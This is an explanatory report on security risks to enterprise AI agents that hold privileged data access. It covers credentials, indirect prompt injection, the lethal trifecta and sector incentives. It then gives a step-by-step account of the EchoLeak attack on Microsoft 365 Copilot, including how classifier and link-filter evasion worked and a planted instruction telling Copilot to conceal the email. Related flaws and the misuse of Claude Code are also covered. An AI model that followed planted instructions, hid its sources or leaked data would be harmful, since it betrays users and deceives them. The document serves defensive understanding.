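# Cyber threats to AI agents with privileged access to sensitive enterprise data

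## How an enterprise AI agent works and where attackers can get in

An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools and data, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, query a customer database, change a record or start a payment, and then choose its next step based on the result. Companies and public bodies use agents for customer support, invoice processing, data analysis and software maintenance. This work requires privileged access, which is permission to read or change data or systems that ordinary users and outsiders cannot reach.

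Anyone who steers such an agent, poses as one of its users or steals its credentials gains some or all of that access. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can enter or influence it. An agent's attack surface includes the usual weaknesses of business software, such as stolen passwords and badly written web applications. It also includes an unusual weakness, which is that text the agent reads can change what it does.

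### The parts of an agent

Most of an agent is conventional software wrapped around a model. Microsoft's developer documentation lists four components: a model, an orchestration layer, memory and tools. The model takes in text and produces text. The orchestration layer is a loop of ordinary code that sends text to the model, carries out any action the model's output calls for, adds the result to the text and repeats until the task is finished.

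Before anyone uses the agent, the developer writes a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. It describes the agent's job, its limits and the tools available to it. A tool is a function that the software can run on the model's behalf, such as "look up an account" or "send an email". Connectors link the agent to outside tools and data sources, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that an MCP server can offer an agent both read-only data, such as files, and tools that act on other systems. The first version of MCP had no authentication, and its developers added it after users raised the problem.

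Retrieval means searching an organisation's files and messages and placing the results in the model's input. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software converts each passage of each document into a list of numbers that represents its content and stores these lists in an index. The software then converts the query in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones. Credentials are the keys and tokens that the agent's software uses to prove to each system that it is allowed access.

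### One request, from email to draft

For example, a bank might use an AI support agent to help staff answer customers. A customer writes to ask why the bank charged her an overdraft fee twice in March. An employee sees the message in the queue and asks the agent for a reply.

At this point the agent's context, the running text that the software sends to the model, holds only the system prompt. The software adds the employee's request and sends everything to the model, which responds with a call to the email tool. The software runs the tool and adds the customer's email to the context. On the next pass the model calls the account-lookup tool. The software attaches a credential, and the banking system checks it and returns the customer's name, balance and recent transactions as more text. On the third pass the agent retrieves the bank's policy on fees, and on the fourth it reads a note in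 memory that the same customer complained about a charge in January. The model then writes a draft explaining that the second fee was a mistake, and the employee reads it and presses send.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the general pattern and divides the context into instructions and data. The instructions are the system prompt and the employee's request. The data is whatever the tools return, which should inform the agent's work but not direct it. Even within a single email, different parties control different parts. The mail system generates the message's identifier and sender field, while whoever wrote the message fully controls the subject line and body.

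The customer's details also end up in more places than the draft. When a model only answered questions, a firm could protect privacy in one place, by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that this single checkpoint no longer exists with an agent, because sensitive data passes through the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the values it sends to tools and the notes it saves. If the bank's agent put an account number into a web search, a filter on the finished reply would miss it.

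### How the agent gets its access

The banking system answered the lookup because the agent's software presented a credential. Usually this is an access token, which lets software act on an account without its password. Many such tokens follow a standard called OAuth, which replaced the practice of giving outside applications the account password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it got far more access to the account than it needed. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

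Under OAuth, the owner signs in to a server that both sides trust and approves a request, and the server issues the application an access token. The token grants specific permissions for a set period. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

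A common type is the bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The sample token in the standard expires after 3,600 seconds, so a thief could use it for at most an hour, whereas a static key with no expiry date has no such limit.

What the thief can do in that time depends on whose permissions the credential carries. Under delegated access, the agent works with a user's permissions. The bank employee signs in, and the agent's platform exchanges her token for one that carries both her permissions and the agent's identity. Microsoft describes this arrangement for agents on its Foundry platform and says the agent can reach only what the user is allowed to open and has consented to let it access. A thief with this token has one employee's access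 until the token expires or the bank revokes it. Her refresh token is more useful to the thief because it can obtain new access tokens, although the thief may also need the application's own secret to use it.

Many agents act as the user without identifying themselves, which South calls impersonation. This makes a breach harder to investigate, because the logs often record an agent's request exactly as they would record the employee's own. An investigator then cannot tell the employee's lookups from the agent's, or from those of a thief who holds the token.

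An agent can also have its own service account, with permissions assigned by administrators. This suits a support agent that works overnight, when nobody is signed in. But the account is a much more valuable target, because any customer might write in and the agent must therefore be able to read every customer's record. Anyone who steals the account's credential can read those records too, at any hour. Some agents also have a full user account, and Microsoft gives the need for a mailbox or a Teams channel as the typical reason. A thief could use that account to write to staff under a name they already trust.

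Microsoft's scheme also includes a "blueprint" that holds the login credentials for a whole class of agents, while each agent's identity holds its permissions. Compass Security (2026), a security firm that examined the design, warns that if the blueprint's credentials are compromised, every agent identity under it may be affected. For production use, Microsoft recommends a type of blueprint credential that involves no stored secret, so an attacker has less to steal.

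The weakest arrangement is a key or identity that many users or agents share. On Foundry, all the unpublished agents in a project use one identity, and Microsoft tells developers to treat it as having a "broader blast radius". Anyone who steals a shared credential gets the combined access that all its users need. The log records all of them under one name, and revoking the credential stops everyone's work, which gives the firm a reason to hesitate. OAuth was meant to solve roughly the same problem with shared passwords.

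A firm can restrict access much more narrowly than this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes an invoice agent that holds a separate short-lived credential for each system: one to read invoices, one to read purchase orders and one to make payments within strict limits. In its sample rule, the payment system accepts a request only if the agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. A thief who stole the invoice-reading credential could only read invoices. This design follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

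### Why instructions hidden in data work

An attacker can also steer the agent without stealing its credentials. Suppose the email about the overdraft fee contains an extra paragraph, in white text on a white background, with instructions to look up another customer and include that person's balance in the reply. The employee doesn't see the paragraph, but the email tool returns it with the rest of the message, and the model may act on it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in an email, document, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

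Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database engine the command and the user's input separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. It receives the system prompt, an employee's request and a stranger's email as one sequence, and no mechanism inside the model enforces a difference between them.

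Choi and colleagues put the same point in a formula. Write *I* for the instructions, *D* for the data that the tools return and *A* for the attacker's text. In simplified form, an injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *D* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*)

The attacker could write only to the data (left), but the model's output is nearly the same as if the attacker had written to the instructions (right).

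Developers try to build the missing boundary by training models to prioritise genuine instructions, marking outside content with special labels and running detectors over incoming text. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction on a technology that has none, so they reduce the chance of an attack without ruling it out. He thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully solved. Choi and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest agent defences they tested, but that planted text posing as trusted data, such as a sender's name, succeeded up to 50% of the time. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

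Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers often confuse this attack with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its maker forbids. He argues that a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, so a firm that confuses the two may ignore a threat to its own data.

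### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security researchers called this problem the confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case behind the term. Tymshare, which sold computer time, had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Nobody had broken in and each check worked as its programmers intended, but the compiler overwrote the billing records because the operating system allowed it to write in that directory.

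Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the trick would fail because she had none for the billing file.

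The bank's agent has the same double authority, but the two sources are harder to separate. In Tymshare's compiler, a programmer could see that a file name came from the user. When the agent calls the account-lookup tool, the model generates the account number after processing the bank's instructions together with a stranger's email, and nothing in the output shows which one the number came from. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason.

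Attackers can also misuse an agent without planting text for it to read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written by six agencies from five countries in 2026, describes an agent with broad rights to install software updates. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to, and the system does not check the insider's permissions.

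David C passes on a simple remedy from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once the customer's email was in the context, the bank's agent could look up only her account. Firms will find the rule restrictive, because an agent that reads email from strangers would have hardly any privileges left.

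### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a quicker test of whether an agent could leak data, which is to check whether it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place text in the untrusted content that gets the agent to find valuable data and send it out of the organisation to a place the attacker controls, which is known as exfiltration.

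The bank's agent has the first two, since it reads account records and anyone can email it. The third depends on small design decisions. If the agent sends replies automatically, an attacker can use a reply to get data out. Restricting replies to the original sender doesn't prevent this, because that sender may be the attacker. Having an employee approve each draft reduces the risk, but only if she reads carefully. Even an unsent draft can leak data, because, as Willison notes, a tool can pass on stolen information by loading an image or offering a link to click. If a draft contains an image whose web address includes a customer's balance, previewing the draft may send the balance to the attacker's server. Using plain-text drafts would prevent the image from loading.

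Willison lists 14 cases of this in well-known products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), he adds EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files. Vendors fixed almost all of the 14 quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works when a product's maker controls every part, but less well when a firm assembles its own agent from connectors, since each connector may supply another of the three capabilities without anyone checking the combination. GitHub's official MCP connector supplied all three by itself, since it could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private code and publish the result.

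The test covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do harm. An agent with no outward channel could follow a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank details, and the firm would then pay the attacker through its normal process. For agents that can write to records or move money, the firm has to consider the worst action the agent is permitted to take, as well as where data could go.

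### The entry points

An attacker has six places to start:

- Content the agent reads. Emails, shared documents, web pages and support tickets can all carry planted instructions, and the attacker needs no account on the firm's systems to send them.
- User identity. Someone who convinces the platform that they are an employee can put the agent to work with that employee's access, and the agent will treat their requests as genuine.
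- Stored credentials. A thief with a token can go straight to the customer database and bypass the model, along with every rule in its system prompt.
- The underlying platform. An agent runs on servers, databases and web interfaces, and an ordinary flaw in any of them can expose the conversations and files that the agent handles.
- Connectors. A connector often comes from a third party and holds its own credentials for the system behind it. The text it returns goes into the model's context, where it can carry instructions.
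- Memory. Text that an attacker gets into an agent's memory today can resurface weeks later, in a session with a different user who never saw the original message.

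## Why agents in banks, hospitals and government attract attackers

All businesses that use agents have these entry points, but attackers have extra reasons to look for them in regulated sectors such as banking, insurance and health care. Firms in these sectors must by law protect data and report breaches. Government departments hold similar data.

Agents are already common in finance. The newest figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 100 regulated firms completed it, and 80% had deployed agents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网财经's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) gives a lower figure from an international survey, in which 52% of financial firms were experimenting with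 agents. Firms in both surveys reported their own use, and "deployed" can mean anything from a pilot in one office to a system that serves every customer.

### One agent instead of many logins

The support agent in the overdraft example reads a bank customer's emails, transactions and complaint history from three systems to write one reply. An attacker who controls the agent can get all this data without breaking into each system separately. The agent also does the searching, so the attacker doesn't need to learn how each database works.

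The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. A firm gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. Survey results suggest that the conditions for such an attack are common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that agents work with internal applications at 56% of organisations, cloud infrastructure at 44% and data platforms at 37%. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and only 17% were very confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and suitably limited access.

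These numbers deserve some caution because Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions. The 228 respondents were IT and security staff from organisations of all kinds, and most of the 74% only "somewhat" agreed. The survey shows that these staff suspect agents have too much access, but nobody checked the agents' actual permissions.

Employees, rather than the IT department, grant some of this access. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that workers connect AI tools to email, cloud storage and customer databases, and 16% share login credentials and passwords with them. Okta sells login software, so it too benefits from alarming results.

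### Access at any hour

An agent with its own service account can work all night and may stay active after its project ends, whereas an employee logs off in the evening and loses her account when she leaves the firm. The consultancy Kroll uses the term "ghost agents" for forgotten agents that have valid credentials and no owner, and warns that firms often never change the credentials their agents use.

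A fifth of Baron's respondents said their agents' credentials change continuously or with each use, which would leave a thief very little time to use them. But 9% said the credentials rarely or never change, and 33% did not know. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the average time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days, and a stolen credential that nobody changes could work for that whole period.

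A firm also can't switch off an agent it doesn't know about. In a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations had unknown agents running on their systems and 65% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. According to TechIntelPro, the survey drew 418 responses, and Token Security, the company connected with it, sells software that discovers agents. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of organisations had experienced an agent incident. The 18-point gap on nearly the same question suggests that the answer depends heavily on who responds and what they count as an incident. Both figures are too high to dismiss, but neither reliably estimates how often criminals attack agents.

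### Activity under a trusted name

If a thief uses the bank's support agent to open 500 customer records, the log shows the agent opening customer records, as it does every day. For the same reason, the Australian Signals Directorate expects the audit logs in the procurement scenario to look legitimate and delay detection. Monitoring software usually looks for departures from normal behaviour, so an attacker who stays within the agent's usual work may not trigger an alert.

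According to Baron, 43% of organisations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% let them work under a human user's identity. In the same survey, 68% could not tell an agent's actions from a person's "very clearly". The report's headline slightly overstates this by saying they cannot do so clearly. Meanwhile, 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

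In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including financial, health care and government bodies. The attackers sent commands through legitimate interfaces with standard utilities, and Kroll notes that much of this traffic would have looked routine to a security team. The attackers used their own agent, so the case is only indirect evidence of the risk to agents inside these organisations. Someone who took over a victim's own agent would be even harder to spot, because the organisation expects that agent on its systems.

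The Cloud Security Alliance survey with the 47% figure found that firms took hours or even days to detect and respond to agent incidents, far less than the 247 days for an average breach. But many of those incidents were probably minor, and respondents could report only the ones their firms had found.

### What the data is worth

Most attackers in these sectors want money. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found a financial motive in 98% of breaches in finance and 99% in health care. In government, only 69% of breaches had a financial motive, while 33% had an espionage motive. Spies don't need to sell the data, and would value an agent that can quietly search a ministry's files for months.

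Criminals can profit from records by using them, selling them or threatening to publish them. Patient details can be used for identity theft and insurance fraud, as Becker's Hospital Review explains in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (2026). This makes resale plausible but doesn't show what a record sells for. The evidence for extortion is better. Attackers threatened public disclosure, media exposure or other reputational harm in 41% of ransomware incidents, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of IBM's 2026 breach study. Hospitals and banks are vulnerable to such threats because patients and customers trust them with private information. However, paying a ransom can't keep a breach secret where the law requires the firm to report it.

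IBM's annual study is the usual source for the cost of a data breach. For the latest edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) sponsored the research and analysed the results. The global average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million, from $4.44 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Health care remained the most expensive sector, but its average cost fell while finance's rose.

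| Average cost of a breach | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | $4.44 million | $4.99 million | +12% |
| Health care | $7.42 million | $6.64 million | −10.5% |
| Finance | $5.56 million | $6.29 million | +13% |

The sector averages are less reliable than they look. The 602 organisations came from 17 industries, or about 35 per industry if the groups were equal, so a few very expensive breaches could move an average noticeably. CyberScoop reported that the health care figure had already dropped 24% the year before. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in high numbers but no obvious reason to favour one sector over another. The gap between these two sectors and the overall average is better supported than either sector's change since 2025.

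More importantly, these figures measure victims' losses, not attackers' earnings, and a bank can lose millions in an attack that earns the attacker nothing. The average in the 2025 edition covered detection, lost business, response and notification, none of which goes to the attacker. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment among those who did was $139,875.

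### Old systems, shared suppliers and permanent records

Banks and hospitals often keep their central records on old systems. These systems were partly protected because few people could reach them, since a clerk needed an account on the internal network and had to know the right commands. A connector that links an AI agent to such a system removes some of that protection. If a bank connects its support agent this way, a stranger's email can influence a query to a database that outsiders could not reach before. The old system may also recognise only the connector's account, so it cannot check which employee or customer the query is for.

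No one knows how often attackers exploit this. Baker Donelson considers old infrastructure a significant weakness because 30% of breaches in IBM's study involved data stored on firms' own premises, up from 20% two years earlier. But servers on the premises may be new, and the figure covers all kinds of breaches, so the danger from agents is mainly inferred from how connectors work.

The evidence on shared suppliers is much stronger than the vendor surveys because it comes from regulators, who had nothing to sell, though their sample is small. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). 凤凰网财经 adds that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood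 their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's security assurances.

Buying agents from several suppliers doesn't necessarily spread the risk. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, warns that different suppliers may depend on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. A bank could buy agents from three companies and find that all three use the same login provider. An attacker who broke into such a provider could gain access to many banks. Thieves used stolen access tokens in a similar way in the Salesloft Drift breach.

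Health records are also unusual because nobody can replace them. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one within days, but a hospital cannot issue a new diagnosis or genetic test result, so a criminal can use the same file to threaten a patient years later. Encryption offers only partial protection. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, 53% of organisations in IBM's study had failed to encrypt their sensitive data in storage and in transit. Even a hospital that encrypts everything must give its agent readable records, and anyone who gains control of the agent can read them too.

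### The case that attackers have cheaper targets

Regulated firms have been careful about what they let agents do alone. Only 2% of the firms in the British survey gave agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected them to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions, according to 凤凰网财经. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were back-office functions.

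This caution protects money better than it protects data. If a person must approve each payment, an attacker who controls the agent still has to fool that person. But the agent doesn't usually ask permission to read a file, and back-office work can involve a firm's most sensitive files. The six national agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed this advice would give attackers much less to steal, but it could not run the support agent in the overdraft example.

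Finance may also have stronger defences, though the evidence is weak at best. In Verizon's data, 34% of security incidents in finance ended in confirmed disclosure of data, compared with 96% in health care. But Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons. Financial firms may also report more incidents that don't expose data, such as floods of traffic meant to take a website offline.

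The stronger objection is that ordinary methods still work. Verizon's figures show how attackers first got in, and how many breaches involved a third party:

| Share of breaches | All sectors | Finance | Health care | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched or other software flaw | 31% | 22% | 20% | 40% |
| Phishing | 16% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Stolen or weak credentials | 13% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
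| Third party involved | 48% | 34% | 32% | 36% |

IBM's study ranks phishing first instead of software flaws, but both are conventional methods. Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon changed how it classified some attacks, which partly explains the low figure for credentials. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, and the median fix took 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes brokers who package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware groups. An attacker who can buy a working password has little reason to spend weeks on an email that may not fool an agent.

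Verizon's data ends in late 2025, before agents became more common in 2026. It also doesn't cover most of the recent growth in AI tools that find software flaws, which probably makes ordinary attack methods even easier to use.

Attacks on AI systems often begin with ordinary security flaws. In IBM's study, 21% of breaches involved AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). These figures cover more than agents, but they suggest that attackers often reach AI systems without having to deceive the model.

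The evidence on break-ins up to late 2025 favours the sceptics, since software flaws, phishing and stolen passwords were the main ways in. It does not settle whether agents make a firm a more attractive target, because Verizon's categories record how attackers got in, not what they used afterwards. If a criminal bought an employee's password and had her agent collect every file she could open, the breach would presumably count as a case of stolen credentials, even though the agent made the password worth more. Investigators could test this by recording, for each breach, whether an agent had access to the stolen data and whether the attacker used the agent.

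## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's private data by sending an email to one employee. The outsider needed no password, and the employee didn't have to open the email. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

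*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the attack in *EchoLeak* using public information. They were not involved in the discovery and did not rerun the attack.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The public record at GCVE (2025) also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that is easy, remote and possible without an account. The main difference is that only Microsoft's score accounts for damage that could spread beyond Copilot itself.

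### From an unread email to the attacker's server

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, files and Teams chats she can open. Suppose an attacker's email has been in the inbox of a claims handler at an insurer for a week. She spends the morning asking Copilot about a customer's medical claim, then asks how parental leave works.

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft uses to detect planted instructions and keep them away from the model. The classifier would have flagged a crude order telling Copilot to ignore its rules, so Aim Labs worded the instructions as a request to the recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers, but more examples may not be enough. Ordinary business emails also ask people to find and send things, and the attack's wording doesn't reveal that software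 will carry out the request.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It looks for passages close in meaning to the user's question, so an email about one subject would rarely come up. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each disguised as a guide to a different personnel topic and repeating the instructions. The claims handler's question matches the section on leave, so Copilot adds a stranger's text to the same context as her conversation about the medical claim.

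The team also explored a subtler way to get an email retrieved. Using an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers, they found that changing some characters could cut the similarity between two versions of a text to 0.7, where 1 is the closest possible match. That was lower than the similarity between greeting-card messages and the philosophy of science. An attacker could use such changes to spread copies of the same instructions across an index, if the language model could still read them. But Aim Labs didn't know which conversion model Copilot used, so it kept to the fake guides. The guides worked for various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

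The planted instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, so that opening the address would send the information to the attacker. Microsoft had expected this and used a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers. However, Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a text-formatting notation that allows several ways to write a link. The filter recognised the common one, with the address right after the link's text, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this stage, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

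Browsers load images automatically, so an image needed no click, and the same variant notation got the image past the filter. Microsoft had one more barrier, a content security policy. This policy lists the domains from which a web page may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

Aim Labs searched the list for a permitted service that would pass the request on. One SharePoint feature worked, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that fetches previews of web pages worked without an invitation. The claims handler's browser would request an image through Teams, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server would then contact the attacker's server with the details of the medical claim in the web address.

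The email also contained an instruction, addressed to the recipient but meant for Copilot, not to mention the email, and gave compliance as the reason. Copilot therefore did not list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### What "zero-click" meant, and who was harmed

Aim Labs called EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee never had to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The email took effect only when she asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, so the attacker could not choose the timing. This would not have been much of an obstacle at a firm whose staff use Copilot every day.

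The attacker also had limited control over what to steal. EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files fetched for the question, but not the whole mailbox at once. Ravia describes the result as a complete compromise of data "integrity", which is the wrong word because the attack copied data without altering it. Microsoft scored the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as low.

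Nobody has found evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Much of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which was best placed to detect an attack because it runs both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data. Detecting one would have been much harder for a customer, since Copilot's answers did not mention the email.

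Ravia knows of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but customers could have limited the loss. In an article on its defences published the month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) recommends sensitivity labels and data-loss rules that stop Copilot from summarising certain files. These could have protected a labelled medical report, but not details that the claims handler had typed into the chat.

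### Does "LLM scope violation" need its own name?

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for the confused deputy problem in Copilot, where instructions from an untrusted source lead a model to use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Here, an email from outside the insurer led Copilot to use information from inside it.

Ravia defends the new term with an example from ordinary software. "Buffer overflow" covers many errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once researchers had singled out one kind, the stack overflow, they could develop a defence for it, the stack canary, which makes most such attacks fail. Willison, however, regards EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta and thinks the pattern is not new and does not need a name.

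Willison is right that the mechanism is old, and Aim Security had a commercial reason to announce a new category, since it developed a product to block scope violations. But Aim Labs' definition is useful because it suggests checking whether outside text has influenced the use of inside data. The classifier looked for suspicious wording and found none, whereas the result of this check would not depend on how the attacker worded the email. The model cannot do the check reliably, so the software around it would have to track where its inputs came from.

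### Four similar flaws

Researchers have since disclosed several flaws that resemble EchoLeak. Three of the four below were in Microsoft's Copilot products:

| Flaw | Product | How the instructions arrived | What the employee did | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked a question | Image, relayed by Teams |
| GeminiJack (December 2025) | Google Gemini Enterprise | Email, calendar invitation or shared document | Ran a search | Image, sent directly |
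| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Inside a link | Clicked the link | Image, relayed by Bing |
| CoSnitch (August 2026) | Consumer version of Copilot | Inside a link | Clicked the link | Web page that Copilot fetched |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked a question | Image, link to a saved file, or code |

GeminiJack is the closest match to EchoLeak outside Microsoft. Noma Security, which found it, reported it to Google in June 2025. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, an attacker could plant text that made Gemini run a search the attacker chose, such as for emails from the sales department, and put the results in an image's address. This gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak, which took whatever was already in the context. The attack was also simpler. Noma's researcher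 told TechNadu, in *New AI-Native Threat*, that Google did not filter the HTML in Gemini's output, so the attacker needed neither an unusual link format nor a relay.

Google had resolved the flaw by November 2025, but accounts of the fix differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google fully separated Vertex AI Search, the search platform involved, from Gemini Enterprise. Noma's research lead told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Both may be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google fixed the underlying cause or only blocked this attack route.

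Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which some accounts confuse with EchoLeak because both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so neither she nor an email filter had much reason to distrust it. The address contained search words, which Copilot treated as instructions to search her mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. The subject line alone can do damage if it contains a login code.

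Microsoft's defence against images in Copilot's output was to convert any HTML in an answer into harmless text once Copilot had finished writing it. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing, and requested the image before the conversion took place. The request went to Bing, a permitted domain, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although The Next Web gives its numerical score as 6.5, well below EchoLeak's 9.3. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) notes no reports of active exploitation.

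The team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, also found ReLeak, the newest set of attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three separate zero-click chains and quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), one chain used code, and a documented block on outbound traffic failed to stop it. Microsoft fixed the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks. ReLeak was research, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign".

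### Fixing one path at a time

In its 2025 article, Microsoft says it does more than repair the specific flaw in each report. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image-based leak, Microsoft blocked that technique and then took similar steps against other routes, such as certain untrusted links. It calls such blocks deterministic, meaning they guarantee a particular attack will fail.

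SearchLeak and ReLeak count against this claim, because both could send data out through an image more than a year after EchoLeak's fix. Microsoft closed the Teams route, and a year later Varonis used Bing for the same purpose. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Ravia printed in his EchoLeak report, so Microsoft had a public list of places to check for other relays.

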